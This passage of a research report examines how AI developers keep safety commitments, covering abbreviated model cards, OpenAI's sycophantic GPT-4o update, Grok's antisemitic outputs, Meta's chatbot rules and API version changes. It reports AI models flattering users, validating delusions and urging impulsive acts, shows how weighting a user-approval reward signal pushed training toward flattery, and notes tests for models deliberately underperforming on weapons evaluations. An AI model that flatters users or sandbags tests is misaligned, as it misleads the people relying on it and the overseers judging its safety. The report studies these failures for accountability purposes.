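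- it creates no materially different ways for the harm to occur
- it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error
- the developer knows of no other difference that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The second condition is much stricter than Google's test of a "material" increase. Live Translate would probably meet the condition. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench, so if that benchmark counts as relevant, the model would have difficulty meeting the condition for risks from automated AI research. The European rule shows that a regulator can allow inheritance and still limit it by measurable results.

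### What the full reports of 2026 contain

Developers still write long safety reports for some of their flagship models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and published its safety report on 13 October, the day of the model's general release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six pages for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

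A safety report's contents matter more than its length. Google assessed Argon itself for all of its severe risks and described independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It examined whether the model had recognised the weapons tests and deliberately done badly, in which case a low score would not be evidence of safety. It also set out the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model, so readers can challenge them directly. They could not do this if Google had said only that the model was "unlikely" to reach a given level.

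Page counts are a poor guide even within this report. Google wrote about 15 pages on manipulation and seven on cyberattacks, although its earlier models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not manipulation.

OpenAI focused on different subjects in the GPT-6 Astra card. The card's assessment of dangerous capabilities begins on page 71, after long sections on the model's conduct. According to the card, Apollo Research and UK AISI both evaluated the model's alignment, and UK AISI also examined how well people can monitor its reasoning.

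Safety reports that cover similar topics can differ greatly in quality. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, much as Google's report does. Yet reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade overall. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with various outside testers. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and its grades cover whole companies, so they are only indirect evidence about any one system card.

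A short document can also be informative. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card summarises Google's findings on severe risks in a single table, including the experts' success in getting weapons information. Two cells of that table contain more information about weapons risk than the entire 3.6 Flash card.

### Fewer late reports, more room for judgement

These formats have probably prevented some lapses. Google published its recent Flash model cards on time, and OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute over GPT-4.1, which had no report, by publishing an addendum. When a report takes days to prepare instead of weeks, a firm on a fast schedule has less reason to leave it until after the launch.

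Adapted reports also change what counts as a lapse. If a two-paragraph assessment based on an earlier model's results is acceptable, a developer can skip most tests on a new model and still keep its commitment. Critics then have to show that the model had changed too much for the old results to apply, which is much harder than noticing a missing model card, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The number of known lapses could therefore fall even if testing gets worse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter Frontier Risk, praises Google's new tracked levels but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

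Inheritance is easiest to defend for a model plainly weaker than one the developer tested recently, and hardest when the new model is stronger and its parent has already crossed an alert threshold. Developers could make such cases easier to check by publishing the scores behind every claim of "no material increase", which they must already have if they made the comparison.

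## Consumer chatbots: engagement targets and constant updates

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it in less than a year. ChatGPT users saw the same model name throughout. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so updates like these could reach hundreds of millions of people without a card or an addendum. If the product-type explanation is right, a consumer firm is most likely to go wrong with such updates, because it can adjust its chatbot cheaply, learn within days whether people like the change, and earn more if they come back more often.

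### How a live chatbot changes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers start with a base model and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

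Engineers try many small changes separately and combine the promising ones into a candidate. After a round of tests, the company runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. If the candidate does well, it replaces the old model under the same name. A safety problem can go undetected at any of these steps.

| Step | What the developer does | How a problem gets through |
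|---|---|---|
| Collecting signals | Records ratings, choices between two answers, and how often people return | People often like flattery, and someone who believes a false answer may rate it highly |
| Training | Combines several reward signals, each with its own weight | A new signal weakens the one that kept a bad habit in check |
| Offline tests | Runs the candidate on stored prompts | Nobody has written a test for the behaviour |
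| Hands-on testing | Has experienced staff chat with the candidate | Their unease has no score, so managers can overrule it |
| Safety evaluations | Blocks a launch mainly if the model helps malicious users | The person at risk is the user |
| A/B test | Compares ratings and usage | The harm is too rare or too slow to appear |
| Monitoring after launch | Searches conversations for abuse | Staff look for fraud and miss distress |

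Training can go wrong even when every change looks good by itself. As an invented example, suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a second signal, based on what users like, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the second signal has a weight of 20%, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. A modest change in weighting can therefore reverse what a model learns.

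An A/B test large enough to detect a small commercial gain can miss a 20% increase in a rare harm. With 40,000 users in each group, a developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who return the next day. If the new version also raises the share who become unhealthily attached to the chatbot from 0.15% to 0.18%, the developer should expect 60 such users in one group and 72 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. To detect that increase as reliably as the rise in return visits, the developer would need about 290,000 users in each group.

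### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them when they needed correction. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

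The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reaction. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

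The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

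In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, gave the fuller account above and announced new launch rules:

- OpenAI would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good.
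- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.
- It would announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations.

The last rule responded to OpenAI's failure to proactively announce the update, which it had expected to be subtle. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did post that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality", but he gave no version name. That comes close to a silent update, meaning a change in behaviour without public notice tied to a named version and date. The Silent Updates Scorecard covers this practice.

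Later reporting suggests that the internal warning was stronger than OpenAI had disclosed. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the candidate's sycophancy, whereas OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The three spoke anonymously, but they all described the same specific event, so OpenAI probably understated what it knew.

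OpenAI also rolled back only as far as GG, a version from late March that Altman had included among the updates that were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

The April launch was a serious failure of testing and judgement, but probably not a lapse, because it is hard to find a written commitment that it broke. OpenAI's safety framework dealt with catastrophic risks, and nobody suggested that the update had made GPT-4o more useful to someone building a weapon. The White House commitments probably did not apply either, since OpenAI already had stronger models. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, discouraged sycophancy but did not promise to hold back a model that fell short. A repeat after 2 May could be a lapse, because OpenAI had by then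 promised to block such launches.

Neither account suggests that testers ran out of time. HH followed GG by only about a month, but OpenAI had the warning before launch and discussed it.

### Engagement targets inside OpenAI

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later ran the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research than usage. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that, of the candidate versions in the A/B test, HH was the one users were most likely to come back to daily.

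A chatbot's return rate can't show whether people come back because it is useful or because it flatters them. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, which is surely true of many users.

User preferences shaped the training as well as the launch decision. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (ziyunli) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular. Engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

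In August 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

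Yet OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although its remaining fans protested. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, or about 800,000 people if ChatGPT still had the 800 million weekly users reported in late 2025. A firm that cared only about engagement would have had a reason to keep the model, although running an old model for so few people costs money.

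Some evidence links heavy chatbot use to harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use hurt them. Still, OpenAI had reason to treat rising use as a possible warning sign.

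### Whether user ratings teach flattery

OpenAI blamed user feedback for part of the April failure. Two broader studies from autumn 2026 complicate that explanation.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, graded pairs of answers from three collections of human judgements. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

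The exception matters for consumer chatbots. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare answers to their own questions, but was slightly negative in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's comparisons, so a consumer product may collect feedback that favors flattery unusually strongly on the subjects where flattery does the most damage.

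The same study found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. This result makes a broad effect more likely, though the study used synthetic profiles and one prepared question at a time.

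Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. The models were already highly sycophantic before preference training. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

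A chatbot's sycophancy is therefore poor evidence that its developer targets engagement, because models acquire much of it from ordinary training examples. But Yang and colleagues studied small models, with three to eight billion parameters, and not a commercial product that its developer repeatedly retrains on users' ratings. Their findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, in which a model that was already somewhat sycophantic became much more so when the company gave more weight to users' approval.

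### Mental health tests after GPT-5

In October 2025 OpenAI added its tests on mental health and emotional reliance to the standard checks it runs before a launch. In November, about a month after the Code Orange memo, it reported results from both for the first time for a new model, GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.1 Instant was more conversational than its predecessor. On difficult stored conversations, it did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on mental health and did slightly worse on emotional reliance. Early A/B tests suggested that Instant also did worse on emotional reliance in real use, but OpenAI warned that such results had wide error bars because bad responses are rare. OpenAI launched both models and said it was investigating.

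The order of events fits the engagement explanation, since OpenAI made its chatbot warmer after learning that users found it cold, and the chatbot then did worse on a measure of dependence. However, the declines were small, and OpenAI published them. People outside the company would not have known about them without the new tests.

It is impossible to determine whether this launch followed the rules of May 2025. OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, but it never said how large a problem had to be. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, it set no threshold for mental health or emotional reliance equivalent to the "High" threshold in its safety framework. It is therefore much harder to show that OpenAI broke a rule about emotional dependence than to show that a developer broke a rule about weapons by crossing a threshold it had set in advance.

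Tests before launch also don't cover what happens afterwards. For much of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed more than a million words of chats in which ChatGPT had convinced a man, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The tools could have caught the problem if staff had acted on the warnings. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

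### Grok's new instructions

A chatbot's behavior can change drastically without new training. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code that runs Grok's account on the social network X. By the next day, the chatbot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the change had revived old instructions. One told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people.

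According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make replies engaging, and to reinforce any hateful views already in a thread. The change was live for 16 hours. xAI wrote that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. Elon Musk, who owns the company, partly contradicted this the same day. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative. Both accounts could be partly right, because the instructions could have triggered behaviour that the model's training made possible.

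Engagement was a direct cause here because it was part of the instructions. Release pace is a less likely cause. Grok 4 came out days later, and a hurried team may have made a careless change, but xAI didn't mention the launch in its explanation. The change wouldn't appear in a count of releases, and a rule that applies only to new models wouldn't have required a test.

Unlike OpenAI in April, xAI had made relevant promises shortly before the failure. On 14 May 2025, someone at the company altered Grok's prompt without permission, and the chatbot began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat reported that xAI responded by promising to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

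The July failure followed less than two months later, but a breach is hard to prove. The review promise covered edits to the prompt, whereas in July a change to other code brought back the old instructions. xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed that change. The case that xAI broke its monitoring promise is stronger, because the code changed at about 11 p.m. and xAI says it observed the bad responses the next morning. A team working through the night should have had a chance to notice sooner, although xAI had promised no particular response time. xAI did publish its revised prompts after the failure, and Willison (2025) found further changes on the code-sharing site GitHub the following week. On this evidence, xAI fell short of the purpose of its promises, and possibly of their wording.

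### Meta's internal rules

Meta's case concerned its written rules for chatbots, not a new model or a faulty update. In August 2025 Reuters obtained the company's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of guidance for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. They also allowed false medical information, and false claims about real people if the chatbot acknowledged that they were untrue. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters story.

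Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and contrary to company policy, which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta later restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder (2025).

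Meta's rules allowed the chatbots to behave this way, so a missed test is hard to blame. Speed is also an unlikely cause, because Meta was then releasing flagship models more slowly than its large American rivals. Its product is a more plausible explanation, because Meta puts its chatbots into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which earn money from attention. Belanger (2025), in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, relays a Reuters report that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. That shows pressure from the top, but not that the pressure produced these rules.

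If Meta had publicly promised to prohibit sexualised role play with minors, approving it internally was a lapse. Stone described the policy only after Reuters asked questions, and he did not say when Meta adopted it. The Seoul commitments don't settle whether this was a lapse, because they concern severe risks. A company can therefore keep every promise in a safety framework while its staff manual permits conduct that almost any parent would consider dangerous.

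### Consumer law in 2026

American states have begun to use consumer protection law against harms that safety frameworks don't cover. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, child safety, health data, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The records could provide evidence on whether OpenAI knowingly accepted sycophancy to improve retention.

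Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then reinforced users' delusions and gave them dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for young people and works with outside experts. No court has ruled on the claims, and all of the incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

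ChatGPT for Teens is the consumer case that most resembles a lapse. OpenAI advertised stronger protections on subjects such as suicide and sexual content. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that some of these protections did not work as promised. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes failures in the alerts that parents should receive when a child may be in danger.

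A public promise of a safeguard is a safety commitment, even in a product announcement. If OpenAI promised that the alerts would work and they did not, that was a lapse. The company says no system can be perfect, which is fair if the alerts miss an occasional case but much less so if they miss obvious ones. The accusation has little to do with how often OpenAI releases models, because it concerns a feature the company chose to build and advertise.

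### Hundreds of millions of users

A rival explanation is that consumer chatbots fail no more often than other AI products but have more users. If one user in a million has a dangerous conversation each week, a chatbot with 800 million weekly users will produce 800 such conversations, while a business product with a million users will produce one. Journalists are far more likely to find a case among the 800, so scale also raises the detection probability, *d*.

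This accounts for much of the difference in how many stories people read about ChatGPT and about its smaller rivals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Among hundreds of millions of users, these cases are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT is more dangerous than another chatbot. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people, but many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT.

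A change in training explains the problem with the April update better than ChatGPT's scale does. OpenAI's testers noticed the problem before launch, when few people had used the model, and the company traced it to that change. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Both versions had roughly the same users, so the improvement must have come from OpenAI's choices about the model.

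Failures can also go undetected for some time even when a chatbot has many users. Grok's failure became obvious within hours because Grok posted its replies publicly. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, and OpenAI's leaders first learned of the strange ones in March 2025 from emails users sent them.

Comparisons between firms are harder to interpret. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, developed a sycophancy test in 2022, while OpenAI had none in its launch process three years later. This may be because consumer businesses neglect such problems, but it could equally reflect the priorities of Anthropic's founders. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the rate of harmful responses per conversation at several firms, measured in the same way for consumer and business products.

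## Business and API suppliers: fewer lapses or fewer observers

IBM, Amazon, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Writer sell AI models mainly to businesses and software developers. The best-known disputes over late reports, ignored thresholds and sudden changes in behaviour involve OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Business suppliers may have fewer recorded lapses because their customers make them careful, or because few people other than those customers are looking for lapses.

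A bank that builds a model into its fraud checks needs the model to behave the same way next month, and its lawyers want to read the model's documentation before the bank signs a contract. A supplier that changes models without notice or cannot produce test results may lose the sale. If this pressure works, business suppliers actually lapse less often.

Alternatively, business and API suppliers may lapse as often as other developers, but fewer people find out. Someone who gets a bad answer from a bank's assistant may not know whose model it uses, and will complain to the bank. The bank can then settle the matter privately with its supplier.

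| Evidence | If customers prevent lapses | If few outsiders look |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Business suppliers publish more than consumer firms | No consistent difference |
| Independent checks on whether models change | Few unannounced changes | Many changes that the supplier never explained |
| A business supplier under close scrutiny | Few known lapses | About as many known lapses as a consumer firm under similar scrutiny |

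Some developers get more scrutiny than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight developers but none of the five suppliers above. IBM was also one of the Seoul signatories missing from METR's December 2025 list of safety frameworks. Publishing no framework would be a bigger failure than publishing a model card three weeks late, so a supplier that stays out of disputes over releases may still have broken its commitments.

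### The Silent Updates Scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well nine developers tell the public about changes to models they have already released. Its scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, and the link between safety tests and deployed models. A developer could earn up to 37 points, or 35 if it had no consumer chatbot to compare with its API.

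One researcher scored all nine developers from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence for each score. The other checked that evidence for consistency but did not score them independently.

The mean score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI earned the most points, 23, but Cohere earned the highest share of the points available to it, 62.9% compared with OpenAI's 62.2%. Anthropic (54.1%) and Google (48.6%) came next, followed by xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek with 40.5% each. AI21 Labs had 34.3%, and Meta was last with 21.6%.

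Cohere and AI21 Labs, the two developers without a comparable chatbot, averaged 48.6%, while the seven with one averaged 44.0%. Two firms with such different scores are weak evidence, but they give little sign that business-only suppliers disclose more.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A public change log | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
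| Comparisons of safety between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Change-log entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that customers get the model that the developer tested | 0 |

Customers need the items near the top of the table to know which version they are buying and when it will change. The last two items matter more to regulators and researchers, and almost nobody provides them. Customer demand may therefore lead suppliers to document versions well without providing good evidence about safety.

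The scorecard had only one rater, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed. A low score shows only that outsiders could not find the information, not that the developer did anything wrong. Meta's API was open only to selected users for parts of the study. The paper is also inconsistent about how many developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, giving four in words and three in figures, though either number is a minority.

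### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

The GPT-5 system card shows why detailed documents may not be enough. In the 40-page card, OpenAI reports safety scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can choose a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which snapshot OpenAI had tested.

If an outside tester runs a similar safety test on the dated snapshot and gets a much worse result than OpenAI did, the tester can't tell whether OpenAI tested another version, has changed the model's filters since, or used a different method. Naming the snapshot in the card would help, but the tester would still have to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name were the ones OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they cover the whole service rather than a specific version.

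Outsiders would therefore find it very hard to prove that any of the nine developers had tested a different version or changed a model without notice, so a short list of known lapses is weak evidence of how often either happens.

DeepSeek's API raises a different problem, which is that the model behind a name can change. Customers have been able to request a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over 19 months that name covered ten documented releases, or about one every two months. A company that tested deepseek-chat for its help desk and retested it once a year would have gone through about six releases between tests without changing its own software.

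DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, so a customer who read the notes could have retested the model each time. But a safety evaluation of "deepseek-chat" is of little use unless it gives a date. Google and Anthropic also offer model names that switch to newer versions, and they document this.

Developers could identify model versions better with existing technology. Replicate, which runs other developers' models for its customers, identifies each version by a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the version's contents. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the version has changed.

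### Whether business customers get stable models

Outsiders can measure stability as well as read what suppliers say about it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 API endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they flagged a change only when the shift was far larger than that endpoint's usual variation.

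The study found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. It covered 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and at the average rate for all providers, about six changes would be expected there. Chance is unlikely to explain finding none.

The result supports the view that business customers get more stability. One of the unchanged endpoints was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while OpenAI repeatedly changed the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, including with the sycophantic update of April 2025. The periods differ, but comparing two products from one firm gives better evidence of the effect of product type than comparing firms with different leaders and cultures.

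Elsewhere, models sold to developers did not always stay the same. Five companies that host other developers' models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers also found two changes on the four endpoints they watched at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including one to GPT-4o. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

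A suspected change may not be a lapse, because the method also detects new hardware and software, which may have no effect on safety. The researchers had no independent confirmation of what changed, and they did not monitor Anthropic, Google or Cohere. Still, the hosts' results fit the prediction that an outsider who looks will find unexplained changes.

Customers can also get a different product depending on where they buy it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service planned to offer it for another 143 days. A developer can keep a promise about its own service while other suppliers' customers use the same model with different safeguards.

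Cost is no longer a good reason for leaving APIs unmonitored. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at typical prices. Their method works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as was the case for 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large model marketplace. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a newer method that uses only the text that models return and was tested on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

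### What business-focused firms publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that business suppliers are more open. It scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, from training data and energy use to risk tests and rules for users. It classes developers with an API but no consumer app as business-focused, and those with both as mixed.

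| Group | Developers and scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
| Mixed | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
| Consumer-focused | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 23 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about training data, test results and safeguards. Ordinary consumers can do less with this information.

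The data collection method favours the business group because all four business-focused firms wrote their own reports for the index, which let them disclose unpublished information. Among the other firms, only Google, Meta and OpenAI did so, and they averaged 36. Comparing only firms that wrote their own reports cuts the business group's lead from 39 points to 32, which is still large.

The business average comes entirely from firms willing to take part, and this selection bias is harder to correct for. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers prepared reports themselves for six important developers that did not submit one, none of them business-focused. Cohere declined and received no score. Another company, unnamed, said that this kind of transparency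 was not appropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

Business-focused firms have their widest lead on training data, computing power and other inputs, which have little to do with safety commitments. But they also lead on the five indicators about risks, averaging 60% against 20% for the others. Only four of the 13 developers both tested for risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs and IBM from the business group, and Anthropic and OpenAI from the mixed group.

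Amazon's record fits poorly with the idea that customers secure good documentation. In 2024 it told the researchers it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose how it handled versions of Nova, Titan's successor, although its cloud service labels each model's lifecycle stage.

The ranking changes when companies are scored on safety promises. In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, but IBM only 53%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Palantir and Scale AI 37% each. Some of the commitments were a poor fit for business suppliers, so the low scores may overstate their lapses. Even so, the two studies together suggest that business customers get more information about what went into a model, and that such disclosure is a poor guide to how well its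 developer keeps safety promises.

### Contract limits on testing

Six of the nine developers in the Silent Updates study have terms that could restrict benchmarking, which means running standard tests on a model and comparing the results. Cohere's terms are the most direct and forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall think a company could also use these clauses against testers.

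Companies do enforce such clauses. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. A university researcher would probably be at less risk of losing access than OpenAI, which is a direct competitor.

These terms are unlikely to explain much of the difference between business and consumer firms, because they are common in both groups. Critics have still found much to object to at OpenAI, Google and xAI, mostly by comparing public documents, which doesn't require an account. A ban on benchmarking matters more for lapses that only a test can reveal, such as a missing filter. Cohere's terms could discourage the people most likely to notice those lapses.

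Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing, publish their methods and notify the provider. They also want set disclosure thresholds that would require a developer to repeat its safety evaluation after a large change in a model's abilities and to log any change to a system prompt or filter. They acknowledge that developers could still tune their models to whichever tests the rules used.

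### Anthropic and Cohere

Anthropic's record helps test whether business suppliers have fewer lapses or just fewer observers, because the company earns much of its revenue from businesses and is also closely watched. It releases models often but was not involved in any of the six disputed release decisions of 2025 and early 2026. If business suppliers looked careful only because nobody checked, Anthropic should have about as many known lapses as OpenAI or Google.

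Anthropic's documents are good where scrutiny is most useful. Anthropic was the only developer in the Silent Updates study to name the exact version it had evaluated, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that it ran its evaluations on the final version. Some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. These results are harder to match to the released model, but reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate the worst case.

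Close scrutiny has found weaknesses at Anthropic too. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company because its latest risk assessment did not include a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause, so failing to pause would no longer count as a lapse.

Anthropic's record is therefore evidence against scrutiny being the only explanation. The founders' concern with safety could have produced the same record, so it does not show that customers were responsible. Wan and colleagues place Anthropic in the mixed group because it also has a consumer chatbot.

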